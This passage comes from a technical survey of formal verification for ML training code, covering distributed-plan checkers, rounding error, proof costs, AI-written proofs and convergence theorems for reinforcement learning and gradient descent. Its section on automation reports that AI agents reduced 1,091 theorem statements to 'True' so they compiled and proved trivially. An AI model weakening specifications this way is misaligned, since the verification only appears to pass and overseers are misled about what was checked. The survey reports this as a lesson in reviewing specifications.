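Lu and colleagues tested TrainVerify on 14 real bugs from Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed and nnScaler, which they recreated in an eight-GPU plan for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. TrainVerify detected each bug within a minute. It also found two kinds of faulty plan in nnScaler, which nnScaler's developers confirmed. In one, the plan divided a long text among devices but did not divide the table used to encode token positions to match, so each device treated its part as the beginning of a text. In the other, the backward pass used arrays that nothing had produced, although this error did not reach the generated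 code.

Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks*, consider solvers like Z3 unnecessarily heavy for this task, because the single-device and distributed versions of a model are identical in most places. Their tool, Scalify, instead rewrites expressions and stores them in an e-graph, a data structure that groups expressions known to be equal. Applying a rule such as x · 2 = x + x adds the new form to the group and keeps the old one, so both are available for later rewrites. If the outputs of the two versions end up in the same group, the versions are equivalent.

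Scalify adds rules for arrays spread over several devices. In the vector example, one rule would mark 3 and 8 as partial results of 11, and another would remove the mark after an all-reduce. Without the all-reduce, the mark stays and the outputs never join the same group. Scalify then looks for unmatched operations whose inputs did match, and reports their lines of source code. This is more useful than a yes-or-no answer, since a large model has thousands of operations.

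Many of the bugs Scalify looks for involve the arrangement of numbers within an array. For example, suppose a table has the rows 1 2 3 and 4 5 6, and the next operation needs three rows of two. Reading the numbers off in order gives 1 2, 3 4 and 5 6, while swapping rows and columns gives 1 4, 2 5 and 3 6. Both results have the same shape, so a shape check cannot distinguish them. This kind of confusion caused a bug in the attention code of Amazon's Transformers NeuronX. Scalify tracks each dimension with a symbol and works out whether two sequences of rearrangements have the same effect.

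Zulkifli and colleagues report that Scalify found five previously unknown bugs in Transformers NeuronX and a second Amazon framework, and that it detected and located 17 of 19 bugs they recreated from earlier studies. Judging by the reported figures, Scalify also appears to be far faster than TrainVerify.

| Tool | Model | Devices | Computation checked | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrainVerify | Llama 3, 8B | 512 | Training step | 0.5 hours |
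| TrainVerify | Llama 3, 405B | 8,192 | Training step | 47 hours |
| TrainVerify | DeepSeek-V3, 671B | 2,048 | Training step | 31 hours |
| Scalify | Llama 3.1, 8B | 32 | Inference | 48 seconds |
| Scalify | Llama 3.1, 405B | 32 | Inference | 2 minutes 37 seconds |
| Scalify | Mixtral, 8x22B | 32 | Inference | 3 minutes 1 second |

The times are not directly comparable. TrainVerify ran on a server with a terabyte of memory and Scalify on a six-core processor with 16 gigabytes, which makes Scalify's results more impressive. But Scalify's evaluation used inference graphs, which describe how a finished model computes its outputs, and involved far fewer devices. Inference graphs contain no backward pass or optimiser, so the doubly summed gradient in DeepSeek-V4-Flash could not have appeared in one. Zulkifli and colleagues attribute the use of inference graphs to the framework they worked with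 and see no obstacle in Scalify itself. They may well be right, but Scalify's times in the table do not show how quickly it could verify training.

### What equivalence proofs leave open

An equivalence proof shows that a complicated program computes the same thing as a simple one, so trust in the complicated program depends on trust in the simple one. If the single-device model has the wrong loss, an equivalent distributed version will have it too. OpenAI's reward with the wrong sign would have passed if the sign was wrong in both versions.

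The tools also have their own trusted bases. TrainVerify depends on Z3, about 6,000 lines of Python and handwritten symbolic versions of each operation. About 6,500 of Scalify's 9,000 lines encode rewrite rules and the operations they apply to. A false rule would have the same effect as the axiom x/x = 1, because Scalify could then put two different computations in the same group. Zulkifli and colleagues argue that their rules are sound, but their argument is a weaker guarantee than a proof checked by a small independent program. A missing rule does less harm, because the tool then fails to verify a correct program and an engineer has to investigate the false alarm.

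Some distributed programs that TrainVerify checks differ from the original on purpose. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to a few of its experts, and the distributed version may choose only among experts on some of the machines to reduce communication. This changes the result, so strict equivalence fails. With the user's permission, TrainVerify replaces the restricted choice with the unrestricted one and verifies the modified program. The check can still catch other faults in the plan, but the verified computation is not quite the one that will run.

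TrainVerify also needs a framework that represents its plan as a graph, as nnScaler does. It doesn't apply directly to Megatron-LM, where the plan is implicit in ordinary code, so the Megatron-LM faults used to test it were recreated in nnScaler. The tests show that the tool recognises faults of that kind, but nobody could yet run it on an unmodified Megatron-LM job.

Zulkifli and colleagues write that a verified result rules out software bugs as the cause of a poorly performing model. This is true only of bugs that appear in the graph. Both tools treat each operation as a unit, so a node labelled "matrix product" stands for the mathematical product. Neither tool examines the software that carries out the operation on the chip.

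### From operations to GPU kernels

A kernel is the program that carries out an operation on a GPU. Programmers often reorganise a kernel's arithmetic for speed, and a proof would have to cover these changes, as in FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for attention. Attention turns a row of scores into proportions using the sum of e^(score − m), where m is the largest score. Subtracting m prevents the exponentials from becoming too large for the machine. FlashAttention reads the scores in blocks, so m isn't available until it has read the last block. Until then, it uses the largest score so far and corrects the running sum whenever a larger one appears.

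If the kernel processes the scores 1 and 3 in blocks of one, then after the first block the largest score is 1 and the sum is e⁰ = 1. The second block raises the largest score to 3, so the kernel multiplies the old sum by e^(1−3), about 0.135, and adds e⁰, which gives 1.135. Computing everything at once gives the same answer. If a programmer forgets to rescale the old sum, the result is 2. But if the scores arrive in the order 3 and 1, the largest score never changes and the faulty kernel still returns 1.135, so a test whose largest score comes first would miss the error.

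One line of algebra proves that the correction works in general, since e^(a−m) · e^(m−M) = e^(a−M). Proving that a GPU program implements it is much harder. Thousands of threads share the work and exchange results through common memory, so the proof also needs to show that no thread reads a value before another has written it, and it needs a precise definition of the GPU's instructions.

TorchLean includes a theorem that FlashAttention and ordinary attention are equal as mathematical functions. In the simplified code that George and colleagues print to explain it, FlashAttention is defined as ordinary attention, with the block sizes ignored, so the proof is a single word. A theorem like this lets a compiler replace one operation with the other in a graph. It does not cover the loop with the running correction, where a bug is most likely, and George and colleagues say that they have not verified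 any GPU kernel.

### Real numbers and machine numbers

Certigrad's theorem, TorchLean's gradient theorem and TrainVerify all use real arithmetic, in which the order of a sum makes no difference. In floating-point arithmetic the order can change the result, as the earlier example with 10¹⁶ showed. In 32-bit floating point this already happens at 10⁸, where the available numbers are 8 apart. 10⁸ + 1 rounds back to 10⁸, so (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0 instead of 1.

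Distributed training routinely changes the order in which terms are added. Suppose a sum has one term of 10⁸ and a thousand terms of 1. If one device starts with the large term and adds the others one by one, the total stays at 10⁸ because each addition rounds back to it. If a second device first adds the thousand small terms and the two devices then combine their results, the total is 100,001,000. An equivalence proof over real numbers correctly shows that the two plans compute the same function, although the machine's answers differ by 1,000. Gradients seldom vary this much in size, so the typical discrepancy is far smaller.

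Real arithmetic is a sensible choice for finding bugs because it ignores harmless rounding, so a disagreement always comes from a difference in the mathematics. But it also hides harmful rounding, such as the lost bfloat16 updates that Plumbline found.

One way to close the gap is to prove a bound on the rounding error. In 32-bit arithmetic, a single addition is off by at most one part in 2²⁴, or about 0.000006 percent. For a sum of n terms, the total error is at most roughly n times this fraction of the terms' combined size. In the example with a thousand small terms, the bound is about 6,000, while the actual error was 1,000. Standard bounds are pessimistic because they allow for every rounding error being in the same direction. In bfloat16, where one rounding can be off by about 0.4 percent, the bound for a thousand additions is larger than the terms' combined size, so it is useless. This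 is one reason GPU code usually keeps running sums in 32 bits even when the inputs are 16-bit.

Bounding the error over a whole run is harder still, because each step starts from the slightly wrong weights left by the previous one. In the one-weight trainer with a learning rate of 0.5, every step halves the errors inherited from earlier steps, so the total never exceeds twice the largest single-step error. Inherited errors aren't guaranteed to shrink this way in larger networks. If each step magnified existing differences by just 1 percent, an error of 10⁻⁷ would grow to 0.002 after 1,000 steps and to about 44 after 2,000. A tight bound on the error from one step therefore may not give a useful bound on the error in the final weights.

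The alternative is a bit-exact specification, which fixes the number format, the rounding and the order of every operation, so that only one output is correct. This requires a foundation like TorchLean's definition of 32-bit arithmetic. The single-device model could then no longer be the specification for a distributed run, because the two add numbers in different orders and their outputs differ in the last bits. The specification would have to state which device adds which numbers and when, and the order of additions inside each kernel. It would therefore resemble the program it describes, and every change made for speed would require a new specification.

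Some kernels cannot meet a bit-exact specification because they add numbers in whatever order the threads finish. Two runs of the same program on the same data can therefore end with different weights. Engineers can replace these kernels with versions that fix the order, though these are often slower. TorchLean offers such versions for selected operations. Fixing the order also makes a training step repeatable to the last bit, which helps people replay a run and compare the results.

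## What formal proofs of software cost

The second premise of the argument from short code is that short code takes little work to verify. The developers of two well-known verified systems, an operating-system kernel and a compiler, recorded how much code, proof and labour each one took, and these records allow a rough test of the premise.

### seL4 and CompCert

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and hardware. Its developers proved in Isabelle that the C code does what an abstract specification requires. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, puts the kernel at 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covers 7,500, and the proof at 200,000 lines. The proof took about 20 person-years.

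Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's developers, objects in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) to how people quote these numbers. People wrote about 165,000 of the 200,000 lines of proof, and software generated the rest. Nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse, leaving 11 for the kernel itself.

*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first verified version of CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. About 14 percent of those lines are the compiler, 10 percent define the languages it handles, and 76 percent are proof. That is 5.4 lines of proof per line of compiler, compared with 23 for seL4 if one counts the full 200,000 lines. The table applies both rates to a trainer the size of microgpt and to a million-line stack.

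| Rate taken from | 200-line trainer | Million-line stack |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 4,600 lines of proof, 5.5 months | 23 million lines of proof, 2,300 person-years |
| CompCert | 1,100 lines of proof, 5 weeks | 5.4 million lines of proof, 510 person-years |

At these rates, one person could verify the trainer in less than a year, so the premise looks right. But the two rates differ more than fourfold even though the projects are similar in size, and neither program contains calculus, probability or GPU code.

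### Why length is a poor guide

Heiser calls the proof-to-code ratio "a meaningless metric" and explains why with a function that sorts a list. If the specification requires only that the output is in increasing order and has the right length, a function that always returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would satisfy it. Requiring every number in the output to occur in the input rules out that function, but not one that turns 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. The full specification must also require each number to occur equally often in both lists. The same sorting code can meet all three specifications, but each stronger one needs a longer proof.

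*Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) found that proof length grows with the square of the length of the formal statement. The sample contained 15,018 lemmas from seL4 and a public archive of Isabelle proofs, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation*. *Productivity for proof engineering* (Staples, Jeffery and colleagues, 2014) found that human effort rises in proportion to lines of proof. Together, these results suggest that doubling the length of a statement roughly quadruples the effort of proving it.

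This matters most for the stack, which at a million lines is 115 times as long as seL4. If the specification grew in proportion to the code, and the proof in proportion to the square of the specification, the proof would be about 13,000 times as long as seL4's, or 2.6 billion lines. The table's figure of 23 million lines assumes instead that engineers could split the stack into 115 independent parts of seL4's size, each with a proof of 200,000 lines. Heiser makes the same argument about modules in general terms and warns that it is vastly oversimplified, partly because somebody also has to prove that the parts work together.

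The square rule describes single lemmas, and whole systems follow it only loosely. In Heiser's figures, the verified kernel CertiKOS has a shorter specification than SeKVM, a verified hypervisor (1,400 lines against 1,700), but a proof four times as long. A small program can also need more proof per line of code than a large one. An unnamed system with 500 lines of Rust needed ten lines of proof per line, while Ironclad, a verified system 14 times as long, needed about five. Both proofs used automatic solvers.

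### The mathematics behind a short trainer

A trainer is short because it uses mathematical ideas without defining them, but its specification must define them. To state that a program computes a gradient, a proof assistant needs definitions of real numbers, limits and derivatives. If the program draws random numbers, as Certigrad does, the proof assistant also needs integrals and measure theory, the branch of mathematics that makes probability precise for continuous quantities.

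Drawing a number from a Gaussian distribution takes one line of Python, but Certigrad needed two definitions of the distribution. The mathematical one takes any function and returns its average value, and the executable one takes a random number generator and returns a sample. Selsam and colleagues then had to define what both mean when one random draw affects the next, and they tried several representations. They wrote these libraries from scratch, apart from the facts they took as axioms. They report that the method substantially increased their workload but made the work less mentally demanding.

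Their paper gives no line counts, but Wang and colleagues do for CompCert4Lean, a version of the CompCert compiler that they moved from Rocq to Lean. Its verified core has 391,963 lines, including 51,178 for floating-point arithmetic and 64,557 for other foundations and libraries. Together these make up 30 percent of the core, even though the compiler, which has to translate arithmetic correctly, never has to differentiate anything.

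Mathematicians need to write such a library only once, and Lean's shared library, Mathlib, contains derivatives, integrals and measure theory. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes a proof that was at first about 3.2 million lines of Lean, and mentions a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from September 2026. The mathematics of gradient descent is much easier than either. When Certigrad appeared in 2017, the lack of formalized mathematics was a good reason to expect proofs to take a lot of work, but it is a weak reason now.

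### Proofs written by language models

In 2025 tests, AI models had mixed success at writing formally verified code. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that on 189 programming tasks in Lean, OpenAI's o3 model wrote correct code for 72.6 percent and a correct specification for 52.3 percent, but completed the proof for only 4.9 percent. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested whether models could write both the code and the proof from a given formal specification. The models succeeded on 82.2 percent of tasks in Dafny, a language whose verifier leaves much of the proof to an automatic solver. They succeeded on 44.2 percent in Verus, a similar tool for Rust programs, and 26.8 percent in Lean.

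All the models together solved 7.6 percent of a set of Lean tasks named after NumPy, Python's library for numerical arrays. These tasks are the closest in the benchmark to training code. Their specifications use a notation that was rare in the models' training data, so the low score may be due more to the notation than to the arithmetic.

Those numbers are already out of date. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that the frontier models of late 2025 "crossed a threshold with respect to formal proof". Researchers have since used AI agents on complete systems.

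Agents produced CompCert4Lean in about six weeks under the direction of one expert. Wang and colleagues had the agents translate definitions and theorem statements first, compare them with the originals, and only then write proofs. When the expert stopped the automatic stage, 471 of 4,908 proof obligations remained, and agents finished these under closer supervision. Of the expert's 1,071 messages during the project, 951 organised the work and only three proposed a technical solution. But the agents were translating a finished development, so they could consult a human proof of nearly every theorem.

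The proof of xv6, a small teaching kernel from MIT, had no such model to follow. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that the work took 102 days from the idea to the final theorem, with AI agents doing much of the proving. Even a team of ten would have spent less than three person-years in that time. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or 240 for every line of code. That is ten times seL4's ratio, for a shorter program, partly because the theorem covers the bytes of the compiled kernel, while seL4's original proof stopped at the C code. Because agents did much of the proving, the proof's length is also a much weaker indicator of human effort than proof length was for Staples and colleagues.

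*Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned a human's written proof into 1,938 lines of Isabelle for $139, or about seven cents a line. The seL4 team wrote roughly 15,000 lines per person-year. At that pace, one person would need nearly seven weeks to write as many lines. The $139 excludes the time people spent reviewing the result.

GPU kernels matter most for training, but *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) points out that the usual Coq benchmarks leave out programs whose threads share memory. *LARK* (2026) describes agents that write Lean proofs about GPU kernels without human help. With the model GLM 5.3, the agents certified 10 of 12 kernels in the first level of a benchmark, both in NVIDIA's low-level instruction language and in AMD's HIP. With Claude Opus 5.5, they certified every kernel in the second level. Of ten production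 kernels, the system certified the nine correct ones and rejected one with a race, a fault in which the result depends on which thread acts first. This begins to fill the gap that TorchLean left, although each certificate still depends on a model of the GPU that the researchers checked by measurement.

### What automation leaves to people

If a theorem statement is too strong to be true, trying to prove it will expose the error, because nobody can complete the proof. In CompCert4Lean, for example, a theorem about floating-point numbers lost two of its conditions in translation, and the agents restored them after finding a counterexample. A statement that is too weak can still be proved, so the proof doesn't expose the error. The first audit of the translated definitions found 1,091 theorem statements that agents had reduced to "True", which is trivial to prove, and all of that code had compiled.

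Reviewing the definitions and statements for such errors and repairing them used about 59 percent of the tokens that Wang and colleagues recorded, more than twice as many as the main proof stage. They suspect that they could have stopped reviewing earlier. But their reviewers had an original to compare against, which people writing a new specification for a training stack would not have.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show in *Verified but Vacuous* that a verifier's approval can mean little. They rebuilt an earlier system in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, and ran it on a standard set of programming problems. The verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the programs. Of those, 94.7 percent made no formal claim about their output, and only 1.9 percent made a claim that used a definition from the specification. The prompt's examples contained no such claims, so the result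 shows a problem with the success rate as a measure but is weak evidence about the model's ability.

In their own system, Vempaty and colleagues required every program to have a claim tied to the specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11 and 15 percent of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. In their example of how this can happen, a specification for finding the largest number in a list requires only that the result be at least 0, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies it.

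Added axioms are easier to catch because a proof assistant can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Wang and colleagues ran this check on 75,348 declarations and found only Lean's three standard axioms. The list for Certigrad's first draft would have been longer, but still far shorter than the proof.

Maintenance is harder to automate fully. Researchers may change training code every week, and the work needed to repair a proof after a change can vary widely. When seL4's developers added a system call that combined several existing ones, they needed a day to write it and less than a week to repair the proof. They also added a new kind of access right, which affected less than 5 percent of the code but took about a person-year to verify again because it broke assumptions used throughout the proof. In a training stack, a new learning-rate schedule would probably resemble the system call, while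 a new number format would be more like the access right, since every bound on rounding error would have to change.

Agents can now do much of this repair. In 24 hours of active work, GPT-6 Astra added three optimisations to CompCert4Lean and kept its main theorem intact. The compiled programs ran in 11.7 percent less time than those from the original CompCert. The theorem could stay the same because an optimisation isn't supposed to change what a program does. But many changes to training code, such as a new loss or a different mixture of data, are supposed to change the result. The specification then has to change too, and somebody has to check that the new one is right.

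### Will verified stacks become normal?

If AI systems can do most of the proving, the length of a training stack matters much less. In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes deploying verified code instead of neural networks. Under this proposal, a person writes the specification, an AI system writes the code and the proof, and a checker of about 300 lines of Python checks the proof, however long it is. He says that the success rate for proving existing programs correct rose from 68 to 96 percent in a year. The 2026 projects make his optimism look more reasonable than it did then. Training software also suits this approach in one respect, because a slow, simple version can often serve as the specification for the fast one, as in TrainVerify.

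A specification can be long even when the proof checker is short. seL4's specification is 4,900 lines long, and a reader has to understand it to know what the theorem guarantees. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* concludes that reviewing and testing specifications matters more than ever once AI writes the proofs. It also notes that only people with access to the best models and a lot of computing power can do this kind of verification.

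Adoption can also lag far behind proof. In March 2026, more than 15 years after its first verified version, CompCert qualified for use on an avionics computer in ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. This was the first time that developers of critical avionics software could claim certification credit for using the compiler. CompCert's developers call the qualification a "huge effort". AI companies face no comparable certification, so they could adopt verified components faster, but they also have less reason to. They will probably start with GPU kernels and the plans for dividing a model among devices, where the specification is short and a silent error can waste an expensive training run.

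## Proofs that a learning algorithm converges

A convergence theorem is about the whole sequence of updates. It states that the weights, or the values a program computes, eventually come within any chosen distance of some target and stay within it. A proof that every update is right does not establish this, as the one-weight trainer with a learning rate of 2.5 showed. The theorem holds for all data and environments that meet its conditions.

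### Stationary points, global optima and optimal policies

The usefulness of a convergence theorem depends on what the algorithm is proved to converge to. The least demanding target is a stationary point, where every slope of the loss is zero, so gradient descent stops moving. A more demanding target is a global optimum, a setting of the weights with the lowest possible loss. In reinforcement learning, the target is usually an optimal policy, which earns at least as much expected reward as any other policy from every starting state.

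A stationary point can be a poor result. For example, the loss 3w⁴ − 4w³ − 12w² + 32 for a single weight w has slope 12w(w + 1)(w − 2), so its stationary points are −1, 0 and 2, with losses of 27, 32 and 0. Gradient descent with small steps from w = −0.5 converges to −1, although the loss is lower at 2. If a loss is convex, meaning its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points, every stationary point is a global optimum. The losses of neural networks are generally not convex.

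### Value iteration

The easiest case in reinforcement learning is an environment whose rules the program already knows. A Markov decision process, or MDP, describes such an environment by its states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state and the rewards. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, so that a reward k steps away counts γ^k times its size. Value iteration keeps a table with one estimated value V(s) for each state s, and repeatedly replaces every entry with

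max over actions a of [r(s, a) + γ · (average V of the next state)],

where r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s.

Suppose there is one state and two actions, a with reward 1 and b with reward 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Starting from 0, the table's single entry goes to 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and approaches 10. Taking a now and acting optimally afterwards is worth 1 + 0.9 · 10 = 10, while taking b first is worth 0 + 0.9 · 10 = 9, so the optimal policy always chooses a. The error after n updates is 10 · 0.9^n, which falls below 0.1 at the 44th update.

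The same thing happens in every MDP with finitely many states and actions. If the entries of two tables differ by at most d, so do their averages over next states, and multiplying by γ reduces this gap to at most γd. The update adds the same rewards to both tables, which leaves the gap unchanged, and choosing the best action cannot widen it. Since the update leaves the table of optimal values unchanged, each update reduces the largest error in any other table to at most γ times its previous size. Such an update is called a contraction, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem it has exactly one fixed point.

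*CertRL* (Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues, 2020) carries out this argument in Coq. Earlier work on safe reinforcement learning had constrained what a policy may do but relied on the learning algorithm without verifying it. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, known probabilities and rewards, and policies that always choose the same action in the same state. *CertRL* also covers policy iteration, which computes the value of the current policy, switches to the action that looks best in each state, and repeats. A switch never makes the policy worse and there are only finitely many policies, so the process must end.

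Real programs stop after finitely many updates, and CertRL also proves what the table contains at that point. After n updates from zero, it holds the best total that any policy can earn in n steps, even if the policy changes from step to step. In the example, the total after three updates is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Programs usually stop once no entry changes by more than some threshold, and the remaining error is then at most γ/(1 − γ) times the largest change in the last update, where γ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, a program that stops when the largest change is 0.01 can still be off by 0.09.

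CertRL's proofs are about mathematical functions on real numbers. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2022), in *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, came closer to a usable program by working in Isabelle, which can turn suitable definitions into executable code. Handling each state separately becomes impractical in large problems, because 30 yes-or-no variables already describe more than a billion states. *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024) covers an algorithm that works with the variables directly and relies on linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear limits. The project verified a checker for the solver's answers rather than the solver itself. Checking can be much simpler than solving. For example, to confirm that 5 is the largest possible x + y when x is at most 2 and y at most 3, one only has to add the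 limits.

### What Q-learning needs

Q-learning does not need to know the probabilities. It keeps one entry Q(s, a) for each state and action, and after each move it corrects the entry for the action it took:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward it received, s′ is the next state, max Q(s′, ·) is the largest entry for that state, and α is the step size.

The table is guaranteed to converge to the optimal values only if the program tries every action in every state infinitely often. Suppose the entry for b in the two-action example starts at 20 and the program never tries b. The entry for a then settles at 1 + 0.9 · 20 = 19, so the learned policy wrongly chooses b.

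The step sizes must also shrink, but not too quickly. The usual conditions, which date from Robbins and Monro in 1951, are that the step sizes sum to infinity and the sum of their squares is finite. If the one-weight trainer's label is randomly 0 or 2 at each step, the best weight is 1. But with a constant learning rate of 0.5, a weight of exactly 1 moves to 0.5 or 1.5 at the next step. If the label is always 1 and the rates are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the weight settles near 0.71 because the steps become too small to cover the remaining distance.

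In *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem* (2022), Vajjha, Shinnar and Pestun used Coq to prove a general convergence theorem that Aryeh Dvoretzky published in 1956. It concerns any process that computes a new estimate from the earlier ones and then adds noise. The noise must average zero given the history so far, and its variances must have a finite sum. Apart from the noise, each step must bring the estimate closer to the target, by amounts with an infinite sum, though steps may include errors in the wrong direction if these die out quickly enough. Under these conditions, the estimate converges to the target with probability 1. Vajjha, Shinnar and Pestun chose this theorem because it implies that several learning algorithms converge. However, their formal proof covers only a single number, not a table or a vector of weights, and they did not prove that Q-learning converges.

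That last step turned out to be substantial. Some early versions of Q-learning set the step size for each entry by counting visits to it, and Dvoretzky's theorem then applies easily. The version people use today shrinks the step size with time. A proof must therefore also show that the step sizes applied to each individual entry have an infinite sum. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, proved convergence for this version in Lean by a different route. The theorem has four conditions:

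- The MDP has finitely many states and actions.
- The program chooses its actions with a fixed policy, which doesn't change as it learns.
- Under that policy, every pair of state and action can be reached from every other, and returns to a pair do not follow a fixed cycle.
- The step size at time t is 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1.

The table then converges to the optimal values with probability 1. In the two-action example, a policy that picks each action half the time meets the third condition, but one that always picks action a does not. The limit of 2/3 comes from the method of proof. If the samples are independent, Zhang allows any step sizes that meet the Robbins–Monro conditions.

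The fixed policy is a more serious restriction, because practical programs usually act on what they have learned so far. Zhang expects that covering such programs will require major changes to the framework. The theorem also does not establish how long convergence takes. In the two-action example with ν = 0.8 and a table that starts at zero, the entry for a needs nearly 3 million steps to come within 0.1 of its optimal value. Because this example has no noise, a constant step size of 0.5 would need only about 180 steps, but the theorem does not cover that step size.

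Zhang had never used Lean before and finished in three months of part-time work, with help from language models. About a tenth of the code proves a formula for an expected value that a human reader would accept immediately. Zhang defends this level of detail by citing errors in published work. A main result in a peer-reviewed paper on a related algorithm was entirely wrong and had to be retracted, and a standard textbook had a major gap that was fixed in its second edition.

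### Baird's counterexample

A table is impractical when the states are camera images or pages of text, so programs use function approximation, which computes values from a limited number of weights. In the simplest kind, linear function approximation, each value is a weighted sum of features of the state. Zhang also proved that the weights converge in linear temporal-difference learning, which estimates the values of a fixed policy in this way. The theorem assumes much the same conditions, and also that no feature is a weighted sum of the others. The limit gives the true values only if the features can represent them.

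In that theorem, the training data come from the policy whose values the program is estimating. In 1995 Leemon Baird built a small environment in which learning fails without this condition. *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (2022) describes a version with seven states and two actions. One action leads to a random one of the first six states, the other always leads to the seventh, and the program takes each half the time. Every reward is zero, so every correct value is zero. The linear formula can represent any table of values, including the correct one, yet the weights of Q-learning grow without bound.

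Two states are enough to show the mechanism. Let one weight w give the first state the value w and the second the value 2w. The first state leads to the second, the second leads back to itself, and all rewards are zero, so the correct weight is 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, an update at the first state moves its value towards 0.9 · 2w = 1.8w. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is

w + 0.1(1.8w − w) = 1.08w.

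But the second state's value depends on the same weight, so the target has risen as well. After 100 updates at the first state, the weight is about 2,200 times as large. An update at the second state multiplies the weight by 0.96. A program that followed the environment would spend nearly all its time at the second state, and the weight would shrink to zero. If the program instead updates both states equally often, each pair of updates multiplies the weight by about 1.04, and the weight diverges. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) explains more generally that updating one state also changes the values of others, and that training on another policy's data may not correct those changes often enough.

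The failure requires function approximation, targets that depend on the program's own estimates, and data from a different policy. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named this combination the deadly triad. Baird proposed applying gradient descent to the mismatch between each value and its target. This method converges, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that it reaches a different solution.

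Deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, has all three ingredients, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Even so, in tests for *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023), neural networks converged stably on Baird's counterexample, which was designed for linear formulas. The counterexample rules out a theorem covering every combination of environment, features and data, but it is weak evidence about how a particular network will behave.

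### Gradient descent on a fixed loss

Gradient descent on a fixed loss is easier to analyse than Q-learning, whose targets move as its estimates change, because the loss should keep falling. Let L be an upper bound on the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. With a learning rate of 1/L, a step from a point with gradient g lowers the loss by at least ‖g‖²/(2L).

This proves the theorem Steinhardt hoped for, that training error falls at every step, as long as the learning rate is small enough and each step uses all the data. For the one-weight trainer, L is 1 and any rate below 2 works, which is why 0.5 succeeded and 2.5 failed. With random batches, a single step can raise the error on the full data, so theorems for that case are about averages or limits.

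The same inequality shows that the gradient becomes small at some step. If the starting loss is F above its lowest possible value, the total decrease can't exceed F, so after k steps the smallest squared gradient so far is at most 2LF/k. The argument doesn't require convexity, so it applies to deep networks with bounded curvature. But it guarantees only a near-stationary point, which could be the one with a loss of 27 in the earlier example.

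Even the curvature bound can fail. If a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and its loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the curvature in the direction of w₁ is w₂², which has no upper limit. A convergence proof for this network also has to show that the weights stay in a region where the curvature is bounded.

More machine-checked proofs of these results have appeared. *Formalization of Complexity Analysis of the First-order Algorithms for Convex Optimization* (2024) contains Lean proofs of how quickly gradient descent and three related methods converge on convex functions. *Formalization of Line Search Methods by Lean* (2026) adds a proof of Zoutendijk's theorem, a standard tool for showing that gradients shrink to zero when a program chooses a new step size at each step.

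The largest collection is in *ProofLoom* (Wang, Li and Yuan, 2026), which used AI agents to formalise 33 algorithms for optimisation with random samples, some for non-convex losses. The agents wrote 490,693 lines of Lean and found 28 discrepancies in the published sources. One concerns sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights where small changes hardly raise the loss. The published theorem assumes that adding noise of a certain size to the weights does not lower the average loss, but its proof uses the assumption for a smaller amount of noise. Wang, Li and Yuan give a loss for which the assumption holds with the larger noise but not the smaller. The loss is 0.4 without noise, and averages 0.473 with the larger noise and 0.382 with the smaller. Their corrected theorem makes the assumption for the smaller noise instead.

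Training can be proved to approach a global optimum if the neural network is wide enough. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, proved in Lean that training drives the error on the training data towards zero in a very wide two-layer network. Each neuron's weights barely change during training, so the network behaves almost like a linear model, whose squared loss is convex. The theorem holds with high probability over the random starting weights and assumes that the training inputs are sufficiently distinct in a precise sense.

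For 16 training examples, the theorem requires a width of at least 2.5 quadrillion neurons, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights in total. The theorem also treats training as continuous motion down the slope instead of a series of update steps, and it does not cover networks that use ReLU. Zhu acknowledges that it has little direct practical use and that practical networks learn in a different way. For deep networks of ordinary size, the general theorems still prove only convergence to stationary points.

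### The reward as written

Negating the rewards in the two-action example, as the flipped sign at OpenAI did, makes the reward −1 for action a and 0 for action b. The best value of the state is now 0. Starting with action a is worth −1 and starting with action b is worth 0, so the optimal policy switches from a to b.

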